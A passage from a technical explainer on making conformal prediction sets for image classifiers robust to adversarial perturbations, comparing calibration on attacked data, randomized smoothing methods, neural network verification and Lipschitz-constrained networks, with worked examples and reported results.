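### Why some experiments found good coverage

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, seem at first to contradict Gendler and colleagues. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, to attack CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers that had not had adversarial training (training on attacked images). Coverage stayed good, but the prediction sets contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 classes. On clean images, the same models' sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

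The difference in coverage comes from the calibration data. Liu and colleagues attacked both the calibration and test images with the same method. They say this is the setting Gendler and colleagues used, but Gendler and colleagues calibrated on clean images.

If the same procedure attacks every calibration and test example, the calibration scores and the new true-label score are exchangeable again, and the original proof applies. Coverage is then at least 90% however much the attack reduces the classifier's accuracy, but the prediction sets get larger.

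Suppose the user in the animal example attacks the 19 calibration photographs before computing their scores. The attack gives most of the true labels very low probabilities, and the 18th smallest score rises from 0.82 to 0.98. A label now needs a probability of only 0.02 to enter the set. The attacked photograph with dog at 0.85 and cat at 0.12 gets {cat, dog, fox} instead of {dog}, so its set includes cat again. But the higher threshold also applies to clean inputs, so the original photograph now gets all four labels.

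The attacks also differed in strength. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, roughly 14 times the radius that Gendler and colleagues used. This helps explain why the sets were so large, but it cannot explain the good coverage, since a stronger attack should lower coverage when calibration uses clean data.

Liu and colleagues also varied the attack radius on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs with 257 classes, using an adversarially trained model. Coverage stayed between 89.7% and 92.7%, while the average set grew from about 22 labels at 4/255 to 43 at 8/255, 79 at 12/255 and 137 at 16/255. When calibration uses the same attack, a larger radius therefore produces larger sets instead of lower coverage.

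An attack that lowers accuracy more does not always produce larger prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 28.49% under PGD and 24.89% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, but the average set shrank from 23.79 labels under PGD to 14.29 under AutoAttack. This is probably because AutoAttack normally stops changing an image once the classifier gets it wrong, whereas PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true label. The calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, would then be lower under AutoAttack.

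### When the defender guesses the attack wrong

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting assumes the defender knows the attack. A real attacker can choose another method or a larger radius after the defender has set the threshold.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the attack used for calibration differs in strength from the attack at test time. They tested two types of network on four image datasets, calibrating with attacks of strength 8/255 or 16/255 and varying the strength of the test attack. Stronger calibration attacks gave higher coverage against the same test attack, and coverage fell or stayed level as the test attack alone grew stronger. When calibration uses clean data, with no attack at all, any effective test attack pushes coverage below target. If the defender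 overestimates the attacker, coverage is above target and the sets are larger than they need to be.

Qian and Xing also estimated how wrong the defender's guess can be. Suppose the user will accept coverage within β of the target, such as 88% to 92% for a target of 90%. For small attacks, the width of the range of test strengths that keeps coverage in this band is approximately

β / (sensitivity × density)

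where sensitivity is how quickly the classifier's probability changes with the input, and density is how closely the true-label probabilities cluster around the cut-off. A classifier that reacts less to small changes therefore gives the defender more room for error, as does one with few borderline cases.

In this formula, a stronger calibration attack moves the acceptable range upwards without widening it. The range did widen in the experiments, so the approximation is not fully accurate at the strengths tested. The experiments used an attack that takes only one gradient step. A more thorough attack of the same radius could lower coverage further, so a defender who calibrates with a weak attack may still be unprotected.

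### Which failure is worse?

For a system that acts automatically, a small set that omits the true label is more dangerous than a large set. In the driving example, an attacked stop sign leads to a loss of 100 if its set is {speed limit}, but only 5 if its set contains all three signs. The system can also easily recognise a full set, but it cannot tell a wrong singleton from a right one.

People who rely on the sets face a similar risk. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that people are more accurate with smaller prediction sets. They therefore have good reason to trust small sets in normal use, but under attack this trust could make a wrong single-label set more misleading.

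A full set passes the case to whoever handles those the system cannot decide. This is tolerable if there is an easy, safe fallback, such as slowing down, and the attack affects few inputs. It is worse where delay causes harm. If a hospital sends every scan with more than one label to a radiologist, an attacker who makes 1,000 scans return full sets sends all 1,000 for review, and an urgent case may have to wait behind hundreds of others.

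## How does adding random noise restore the guarantee?

An attack breaks coverage by raising the true label's score past the threshold. If the defender can prove that no attack within the perturbation radius raises any label's score by more than M, the defender can calibrate on clean data as usual and then raise the threshold by M.

Gendler and colleagues proved that this restores coverage. The true label's score on the clean version of a new photograph is at or below the old threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the label's score after the attack is at most the old threshold plus M, so the label is in the set. The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the change, so it also holds for attacks not yet invented. The defender can't tell which photographs an attacker has altered, so the raised threshold has to apply to all of them.

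M is hard to find. If the score is Lipschitz with constant L, M is L times the radius. But ordinary neural networks have no known useful L, because a tiny change to the pixels can move a score from near 0 to near 1. Randomized smoothing solves this by replacing the score with an average that cannot change abruptly.

### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues named their method randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It makes many copies of a photograph and adds normally distributed random noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. The classifier scores each noisy copy, and RSCP averages the scores.

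The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the photograph. An attack of size r moves the cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the two averages cover nearly the same images and cannot differ much.

To find how much the averages over the clean and attacked clouds can differ, suppose every score lies between 0 and 1 and the clean average is p. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that scores 1 on the images that the attack makes relatively more common and 0 on all others. With normal noise, a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack separates these two groups.

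Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. If a share p of the clean cloud lies beyond the boundary, the centre of the cloud is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations past it (a negative number if p is below one half). The attack moves the centre a further r/σ standard deviations in the same direction. The average score after the attack is therefore at most

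Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

This formula includes neither the number of pixels nor anything about the classifier. RSCP uses Φ⁻¹(p) as its score. An attack can raise this score by at most r/σ, so M = r/σ.

If the four animals' scores in the running example are averages over noise, the old threshold of 0.82 becomes Φ⁻¹(0.82) = 0.92 on the new scale. Adding r/σ = 0.5 raises it to 1.42.

| Label | Average score | Φ⁻¹ of the average | In the set at 0.92? | In the set at 1.42? |
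|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45 | −0.13 | yes | yes |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.52 | yes | yes |
| Fox | 0.90 | 1.28 | no | yes |
| Wolf | 0.95 | 1.64 | no | no |

The raised threshold converts back to an average score of Φ(1.42), or about 0.92. (The old threshold was also about 0.92 on the other scale, but this is a coincidence.) A label now needs an average probability of only about 0.08 instead of 0.18, so fox enters the set and the user gets {cat, dog, fox}.

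Coverage holds because the threshold rises by as much as the worst attack can raise a score that starts at the threshold. Suppose a photograph's true label has an average score of 0.82 when clean and only just qualifies. An attack can raise that score to 0.92 at most, so the set still includes the label. A true label with a clean score of 0.45 can reach only about 0.65, so it would have stayed in the set even if the threshold had not been raised. Once the scores are averages, no attack within this radius can cut the probability of cat from 0.55 to 0.12 or less, as the attacks in the previous section did.

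### Smoothing without raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues tested RSCP with the datasets and radii described in the previous section, and set σ to twice the radius. They used networks trained on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones tends to do badly on noisy copies, which makes the sets large. They estimated each average from 256 noisy copies, or 64 on ImageNet because of limited GPU memory. They attacked the classifiers with a version of PGD designed for averaged classifiers.

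With the raised threshold, coverage under attack was slightly above the 90% target on all three datasets. With the averaged score and the old threshold, it was 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet. Coverage with ordinary sets was no more than 38% on any of them. So most of the recovery came from averaging and from training on noise, and raising the threshold added only the last few points.

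That does not make the raise unnecessary. The figures of 87% and 88% describe one attack, and a better one might lower them. For a user who keeps the old threshold, Gendler and colleagues give a formula for the worst coverage that any attack within the radius could cause. It is the largest value c for which

Q(c) ≤ Q(1 − α) − r/σ

where Q(c) is the calibration score in place ⌈(n+1)c⌉ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so that Q(1 − α) is the usual threshold. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42, which corresponds to an average score of about 0.66. If 15 of the 19 calibration photographs have true-label scores of 0.66 or less, the worst coverage is 15/20, or 75%. As the previous section noted, this limit is more reliable when the user computes it from a separate sample.

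### The average is only an estimate

RSCP's proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), the last two of whom had worked on RSCP, argued in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that without such a bound the guarantee is invalid in practice, even though coverage had looked fine in experiments.

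The threshold depends on all the calibration scores at once, so putting a separate margin of error around each estimate is not enough. If each of 10,000 scores has a margin that holds with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the margins hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%.

Yan and colleagues avoided this with a method called RSCP+, which treats the estimate itself as the score. Each photograph gets its own independent noise, so the estimated scores are as exchangeable as the exact ones would be, and calibration needs no correction at all. Only the new photograph needs one. The defender has to get from the estimate for the clean photograph, which is never observed, to the estimate for the attacked one:

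1. The exact clean average is at most the estimated clean average plus a margin b.
2. The attack raises the exact average by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale.
3. The estimated average after the attack is at most the exact one plus b.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of numbers between 0 and 1, gives b = √(−ln β / 2N) for N noisy copies, where β is the chance that the margin fails. The margin appears twice, so the user calibrates to 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. The set then includes every label whose estimated average is at most

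Φ(Φ⁻¹(t + b) + r/σ) + b

where t is the threshold for the estimated averages.

Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and β = 0.001 in their experiments, which makes b about 0.12. Suppose the threshold in the running example is still 0.82. Adding b gives 0.94, the attack could raise that to 0.98, and adding b again gives 1.09. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains all four animals whatever the photograph shows. The user would need a little over 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph for the set to exclude even the wolf.

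In the experiments, RSCP+ also returned full sets when it used Gendler and colleagues' scores, with all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. The guarantee was now valid, but the sets were useless because they ruled out no labels. By the formula above, 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5 produce full sets whenever the threshold is above about 0.64.

Yan and colleagues' remedy was to change the score before smoothing it. Raising a threshold admits labels that score just above it, so the prediction sets grow little if few true-label scores lie nearby. Their post-training transformation moves most scores away from the threshold in two steps. It first replaces each score with its rank, written as a fraction, among the true-label scores of 500 extra labelled examples. It then passes the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.9, which turns a rank of 0.88 into 0.0003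 and a rank of 0.92 into 0.9997. Almost every score is then close to 0 or 1, but the order of the scores stays essentially the same, so ordinary prediction sets would hardly change.

With the simple score and 256 copies, the transformation reduced the average set from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.06 on CIFAR-100. Retraining the network to produce small robust sets reduced the CIFAR-100 average further, to 18.30, but made no difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the transformed simple score still gave all 1,000 labels with Hoeffding's inequality. Yan and colleagues replaced the inequality with a bound that accounts for how much the noisy scores actually vary, which reduced the average to 59.12. Using more copies also helps because it shrinks b. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies reduced the average set from 2.29 to 1.82 labels.

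There is no proof that the transformation makes prediction sets smaller. Yan and colleagues constructed a case in which it may not, though it helped with both scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Using more than the average

RSCP's bound is also loose because it uses only the average of the noisy scores. An average of 0.45 could come from a classifier that scores 1 on 45% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, and the bound must hold for that worst case. A real classifier's scores may all lie close to 0.45, and an attacker could then shift the average much less.

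Zargarbashi and colleagues developed CDF-aware sets (CAS), a method that uses the whole cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the noisy scores. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 at several levels and records the share of noisy copies that score at or below each level. An attack can reduce a share p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The method uses these reduced shares to compute the highest average score that the attacked copies could have, assuming that every score lies at the top of its interval.

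Suppose that 80% of a photograph's noisy copies give the true label a score of 0.5 or less, the other 20% give it between 0.5 and 0.6, and the average is 0.45. At r/σ = 0.5, an attack can reduce the share scoring 0.5 or less from 80% to about 63%. It cannot push any score above 0.6, because every noisy copy of the attacked photograph could also have been a noisy copy of the clean one. The average after the attack is therefore at most 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.6, or about 0.54. The bound that uses only the average gives 0.65.

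CAS can also apply its bounds to the calibration photographs instead of the new ones. The defender computes the worst possible true-label score for each calibration photograph and sets the threshold from those scores. New photographs then need only their ordinary averaged scores. This saves a lot of computation on ImageNet, where the defender would otherwise have to work out how far an attack might have moved each of 1,000 label scores for every new photograph.

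Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per input and tested CAS on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Cora-ML, a citation network. The Cora-ML data consist of zeros and ones, so the method flips entries at random instead of adding normal noise. CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius and every coverage target, and at larger radii RSCP's sets were two or three times as large, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. Most of these comparisons ignored estimation error. With a correction on CIFAR-10, RSCP's sets grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while those of CAS stayed small. (CAS also has a version for tampered calibration data, which a later section covers.)

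The correction is large for CAS because the defender needs a valid margin for every calibration photograph and for every possible label of the new photograph. The more margins there are, the wider each must be. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reported in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that on CIFAR-10 the sets grew considerably with fewer than about 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS returned every label.

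### One yes-or-no question

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, records only whether a label's score on each noisy copy is at or below a cut-off. The prediction set includes the label if this holds for a large enough share of the copies.

The user fixes the share in advance, for example at 60%. Calibration then finds the lowest cut-off at which the true label passes on at least 60% of the noisy copies for at least (n+1)(1 − α) of the calibration photographs. This is ordinary conformal prediction with a new score, the 60th percentile of a label's noisy scores, so the usual proof applies to clean inputs.

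If a label passes the cut-off on 60% of the noisy copies, an attack cannot reduce that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ), which is about 40% if r/σ is 0.5. The defender therefore keeps the cut-off and lowers the required share from 60% to 40%. If cat passes on 95% of the noisy copies, dog on 70%, fox on 45% and wolf on 10%, the ordinary set is {cat, dog} and the robust set is {cat, dog, fox}.

The step from 60% to 40% is the same for every photograph and every label, so a defender using BinCP calculates it once, while CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration photograph. BinCP also works with scores that have no upper or lower limit, which RSCP and CAS cannot use.

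The greatest advantage is a smaller correction for estimation error. With yes-or-no answers, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Exact margins for such counts are tighter than margins that must hold for any numbers between 0 and 1. As a result, about 150 noisy copies were enough for small sets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski lowered the coverage target to 85% for part of the comparison so that CAS would give informative sets, and BinCP's sets were smaller.

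Without the correction, the two methods gave sets of similar size on ImageNet. So BinCP's advantage there comes from needing fewer copies for precise estimates, and it shrinks as the number of copies grows. BinCP can compute the shares exactly, and needs no correction, when the noise is of one uniform kind and changes are measured by the sum of the absolute differences instead of the ℓ2 norm.

The post-training transformation was already close to this idea. When its S-shaped curve pushes nearly every score to 0 or 1, the average score over the noisy copies is close to the share of copies on which the label fails.

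### One noisy copy

Even with 150 copies, the classifier must run 150 times for every photograph. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduced RCP1, a method that needs only one run per photograph. The user adds noise once to each calibration photograph and each new photograph, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target.

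RCP1 bounds how far an attack can reduce coverage, whereas the earlier methods bound how far it can move a score. For one new photograph and a fixed threshold, let β be the probability, over the random noise, that the prediction set contains the true label. Since β is the average of a yes-or-no outcome over the noise, the same formula as before applies, and an attack cannot reduce β below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

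Nobody knows β for any particular photograph, but conformal prediction guarantees its average. If the user calibrates on noisy photographs to a coverage of 1 − α′, the average β is at least 1 − α′. The remaining step uses the shape of the formula. As a function of β, it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. Coverage under attack is therefore at least

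Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ)

At r/σ = 0.5, calibrating to 90% coverage guarantees only Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or about 78%, under attack. Guaranteeing 90% under attack requires calibrating to 1 − α′ = Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%.

A small example shows why the average is enough. Suppose the true label is certain to be in the set for half the photographs and has a 92.6% chance of being there for the other half, for an average of 96.3%. An attack cannot affect the first half and can reduce the chance for the second to no lower than 82.8%. Overall coverage under attack is then at least 91.4%, above the guaranteed 90%.

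The paper's main theorem gives the same bound in slightly different notation, and its experimental results are close to the formula's values. With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a 90% target, the method calibrates at 96.3%, and measured coverage was 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.4% on ImageNet. At r = 0.5, the formula gives 98.9%, and measured coverage was 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.9% on ImageNet.

RCP1 estimates nothing, so it needs no correction for estimation error and can therefore perform well compared with methods that use many more copies. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage with σ = 0.25 and a radius of about 0.12.

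| Method | Noisy copies per input | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | 256 | 10 |
| RSCP+ with the transformation | 256 | 2.29 |
| RSCP+ with the transformation | 4,096 | 1.82 |
| BinCP | 150 | 2.48 |
| RCP1 | 1 | 2.65 |

The RSCP+ figures come from Yan and colleagues. The others come from the RCP1 experiments, which used far fewer calibration images, so small differences mean little. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, RCP1's prediction sets averaged 33.95 labels, compared with 59.12 for the best version of RSCP+ with 256 copies.

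At larger radii RCP1 loses its advantage. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.75 on CIFAR-10, it returned all ten labels, while BinCP with 150 copies averaged about 5.9. The calibration set was probably too small. At that radius RCP1 has to calibrate to 99.7% coverage, which takes about 370 calibration images, and the experiment had about 205. The threshold is then infinite, as in the first section's example with eight photographs.

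RCP1's guarantee is also weaker because coverage under attack holds only on average over the noise. With the earlier methods, apart from a small allowance for estimation error, a photograph whose true label is covered when clean stays covered under attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker can break RCP1's guarantee if the noise is fixed. The system therefore has to draw new noise for every input and keep it secret until the attacker has submitted the photograph. An attacker who can submit the same photograph repeatedly gets a new draw each time and may eventually get a favourable one. RCP1's sets also vary more between draws than BinCP's do, so a user who submits the same photograph twice may get two different sets.

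RCP1 also works for conformal risk control because it bounds an average outcome instead of a score. A formula replaces the impractical search for the largest loss an attack could cause. The researchers tested this on street scenes, where the loss was the share of a car's pixels that the system failed to mark. They allowed an average loss of 0.15 and set σ to 0.25 and r to 0.06. The formula means the user must then calibrate to a loss of about 0.10 on noisy images. The marked area grew from 8.3% of the image to 11.0%, while the cars covered 5.4%.

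### What the guarantee costs

Robust sets are larger on every input, attacked or not. In the RCP1 experiments on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, sets averaged 14.0 labels at r = 0.06, 34.0 at r = 0.25 and 98.5 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.25, 43% of the sets had ten or fewer labels and only 8.2% had one, so a system that acts only on single-label sets would escalate more than nine out of ten photographs.

Part of this growth comes from the noise. With σ = 0.25, a typical colour value moves by a quarter of the range from black to white, and the classifier must still recognise the image. Gendler and colleagues report that training on noise often lowers accuracy, and a less accurate classifier gives larger sets even before the threshold is raised.

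Protection at a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the prediction sets larger at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.06, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased RCP1's average set size from 2.16 to 2.68 labels. At r = 0.37, the sets contained all ten labels with σ = 0.25 but averaged only 4.5 with σ = 0.5.

A better classifier helps, and RCP1 makes large ones fast enough to use. The RCP1 experiments included a pipeline in which one model removes the noise and a large vision transformer then classifies the result. On a single H-100 GPU, this took 33 seconds for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one noisy copy each, and an estimated 71 minutes with 128 copies each. That is about 0.03 seconds per photograph with one copy and more than 4 seconds with 128, which would be far too slow for a car approaching a road sign. The reported timings for a smaller ResNet imply about 0.2 seconds per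 photograph for 1,000 copies and 2 seconds for the 10,000 that CAS used.

The guarantee protects the user against very small changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.125 allows the attacker to change about 1,000 of the 3,072 colour values by one step each on the usual 255-step scale. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.25 allows a one-step change to about 4,000 of the 150,528 values, or under 3%. The attacker can instead concentrate the whole change in a single colour value, which a radius of 0.25 allows them to shift by a quarter of its range.

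Liu and colleagues' attack is much larger, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. To keep r/σ at 0.5 against it, σ would have to be about 3.5 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything in such a noisy image. With σ at 0.5, RCP1 would need about a million calibration images before its prediction sets could exclude any label. At the same σ, RSCP would raise the running example's threshold from 0.82 to above 0.99999, which admits practically every label.

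## How else can the guarantee be restored?

Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's scores, but its noise makes the sets larger. A defender who has the network's weights can calculate from them how far an attack could move each score, without adding noise. If the defender knows which attack to expect, they can calibrate on attacked examples. In some applications, such as monitoring network traffic, the attacker controls only part of the input, and the classifier can ignore that part.

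### Calculating the worst case from the weights

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation radius, and returns lower and upper limits on each output that hold for every input within that radius. The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a colour value of 0.50 can change by up to 0.01, the verifier starts with the range 0.49 to 0.51 and calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. The result might be that the probability of "cat" stays between 0.41 and 0.66.

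These limits are always valid but usually too wide, because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, even if no single image would cause that. Other verifiers find the exact range but are too slow for all but small networks.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces VRCP, a method that uses verifiers to build robust prediction sets. One version runs the verifier on each new input, and the other runs it on the calibration set.

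In the version that verifies new inputs, the defender calibrates on clean examples as usual. For each new photograph, the verifier calculates the lowest score each label could have on any image within the radius. The prediction set includes every label whose lowest score is at or below the threshold.

If the attacker moved the photograph by at most r, the clean photograph is within r of the attacked one. The true label's lowest possible score within that distance is therefore no higher than its score on the clean photograph, which is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. A verifier with loose limits gives even lower scores, which can add wrong labels to the set but cannot remove the true one.

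In the version that verifies the calibration set, the verifier calculates the highest score each calibration photograph's true label could get after any change within the radius. The defender sets the threshold from these scores. New photographs get ordinary scores, without the verifier.

This works because applying the worst possible change to every calibration photograph and to the new one would treat all n + 1 photographs alike. Their worst scores are therefore exchangeable, and the new photograph's worst score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The real attack cannot produce a score higher than that worst score. Loose limits on the calibration scores can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

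In the running example, the classifier gives the attacked cat photograph probabilities of 0.12 for cat, 0.85 for dog, 0.02 for fox and 0.01 for wolf, so the ordinary set is {dog}. The verifier might find that, within the radius, these probabilities could be as high as 0.58, 0.93, 0.15 and 0.06. The lowest possible scores would then be 0.42, 0.07, 0.85 and 0.94, and the threshold of 0.82 would give {cat, dog}. If the defender verifies the calibration set instead, the threshold might rise to 0.90. The ordinary score for cat on the attacked photograph is 0.88, so the set would again be {cat, dog}.

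Verifying new inputs lets the defender choose a different radius for each one, but it delays every prediction. Verifying the calibration set instead gets the slow work done before deployment, but the defender must repeat it for each new radius.

### How VRCP performed

Jeary and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They calibrated on 4,500 images with a 90% coverage target and attacked the test images with 100 steps of PGD. The attack's ℓ2 radius was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two. The table shows coverage under attack, followed by the average set size.

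| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.20 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with the transformation | 98.3%, 8.36 | 92.5%, 26.38 | 93.1%, 90.64 |
| VRCP, verifying new inputs | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.53 | 95.8%, 72.49 |
| VRCP, verifying the calibration set | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.68 | 96.5%, 77.76 |

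VRCP gave the smallest robust sets on all three datasets, and its results barely changed between random splits of the data. The transformed version of RSCP+ returned full sets in many splits and much smaller ones in others.

However, the attacks were very weak and lowered the coverage of ordinary sets by at most about two percentage points. On the usual 255-step brightness scale, a radius of 0.03 allows a one-step change to only about 58 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. VRCP more than doubled the average set size on CIFAR-10 to protect against changes of this size, and its coverage of 98.6% was far above the target. Much of that growth probably comes from loose limits.

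The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because Jeary and colleagues did not train their networks on noisy images. Yan and colleagues used other networks, and their transformed sets averaged only 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 at a radius about four times as large.

VRCP's clearer advantage is that it can handle more kinds of change, since verifiers also work with the ℓ∞ norm and others. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, ordinary sets had 87.2% coverage under attack and an average of 1.74 labels. Verifying new inputs gave 94.7% coverage and 2.26 labels, and verifying the calibration set gave 93.1% and 2.34. But colour values in an ordinary image file change in whole steps, and this radius is only about a quarter of one step, so the guarantee would not cover any change an attacker could make to such a file.

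The method also works for numerical predictions, where the set is an interval. Jeary and colleagues predicted the total reward in simulated multiplayer games and attacked the description of the starting position. In one game, the strongest attack reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%. VRCP raised it to 98.5% when verifying new inputs and 96.6% when verifying the calibration set, but made the intervals about 65% to 75% longer.

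Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.09 seconds for smoothing. At the CIFAR-100 rate, verifying 4,500 calibration images takes nine hours. On TinyImageNet, which had the largest of the three networks, a faster verifier that gives looser limits took 0.2 seconds per image. Jeary and colleagues say that for large networks, exact verifiers would take too long and fast ones would give limits too loose to be useful. VRCP is therefore practical for small and medium-sized networks whose weights the defender has.

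### Building the limit into the network

A verifier computes a separate limit around each image. With a Lipschitz score, a single limit of L times r holds everywhere, but a useful L is hard to find. Calculating the exact constant of an existing network is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. The defender can instead multiply the constants of the layers, but the product is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, even if the network never stretches a distance by more than a factor of ten.

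Massena and colleagues therefore used networks designed to keep L at 1. No layer can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network cannot either. An orthogonality constraint also makes the layers preserve distances where possible instead of shrinking them, which keeps the limit close to the network's actual behavior. After training, the user can store the network as ordinary weights, and it runs as fast as an ordinary network.

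Their score passes the network's output for a label, f, through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = 1 − sigmoid((f − b)/T)

Here b sets the centre of the curve and T sets its steepness. The curve's maximum slope is 1/(4T), so an attack of size r can change the score by at most r/(4T). With T = 0.1 and r = 0.02, the maximum change is 0.05. If the four animals' scores in the running example came from such a network, the threshold would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Fox, at 0.90, would still be excluded, so the set would remain {cat, dog}. A smaller T separates likely from unlikely labels more sharply but also lets an attack change the scores more.

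The limit is the same for every image and label, so raising the calibration scores gives the same sets as lowering the new scores. The defender therefore does not have to choose between VRCP's two versions.

On the three datasets in the table above, Massena and colleagues' method produced smaller sets than VRCP and the smoothing methods they tested, and its coverage was closer to 90%. They also tested on ImageNet, where they could not run VRCP. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.02, their sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage, and each photograph took 0.012 seconds. CAS, the smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores, returned all 1,000 labels with 1,024 noisy copies and took 7.9 seconds per photograph. Because CAS was so slow, they tested it on only 500 photographs, but their own method still averaged 118.5 labels when limited to 500.

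CAS is no longer the best smoothing method to compare with. RCP1, which uses one noisy copy, produced prediction sets averaging 14 labels on ImageNet at three times the radius, although with a different network. However, the Lipschitz network's guarantee is stronger because it does not depend on the defender keeping noise secret.

The defender has to train such a network specially, so the method cannot protect an ordinary classifier that is already in use. It also cannot be used on networks with standard attention layers, such as vision transformers and large language models, because these layers have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

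The guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes. A defender could in principle cover an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image by using an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. But with T = 0.1, the threshold would rise by more than 4, which exceeds the entire 0-to-1 scale, so every set would contain every label.

A user who finds robust sets too large can keep the ordinary ones and rely on the lower limit on coverage described earlier. Massena and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, this limit holds at every radius at once, so the user does not have to guess the attacker's radius before looking at the curve. On CIFAR-10, the limits obtained with the Lipschitz network were higher than those a verifier gave for an ordinary network.

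### Calibrating on known attacks

Verification and Lipschitz networks require no knowledge of the attacker's method, but the defender needs access to the inside of the network. A defender who lacks that access but knows the method can calibrate on attacked examples instead. The ordinary proof applies if the same procedure alters the calibration photographs and the new ones, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The network can be any size, and the change need not be small in any norm. For example, a defender who expects attackers to put stickers on road signs can put the same kind of stickers on the calibration signs. If the attack is randomized, the defender needs to draw the calibration changes from the same distribution.

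Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, propose that the defender list known attacks, work out how these affect the scores, and adjust the threshold to restore coverage. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender adds it to the list and recalibrates. They prefer this approach to verification, which they argue is slow and makes the prediction sets too large because it defends against changes that no attacker could make in practice.

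A simple way to cover a list of attacks is to run all of them on each calibration photograph and keep the true label's highest score. If the true label scores 0.45 when the photograph is clean, 0.71 after one attack and 0.88 after another, the defender records 0.88. On a new photograph, the true label's score after any listed attack is at most its highest score over the list. These highest scores are exchangeable across the calibration and new photographs, provided the attacks do not depend on the calibration data, so the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the attacker chooses a different attack from the list for each photograph. If the list includes "no change", the guarantee also covers clean photographs.

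VRCP's calibration version uses the same construction, but its list includes every change within the radius. For the photograph above, a verifier might compute an upper bound of 0.96 on the score. A shorter list gives lower calibration scores and therefore smaller sets, but the guarantee does not cover attacks missing from the list. If attackers use a new method for a month before anyone notices, adding it to the list does not correct the sets the system has already returned.

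### When the attack's strength is unknown

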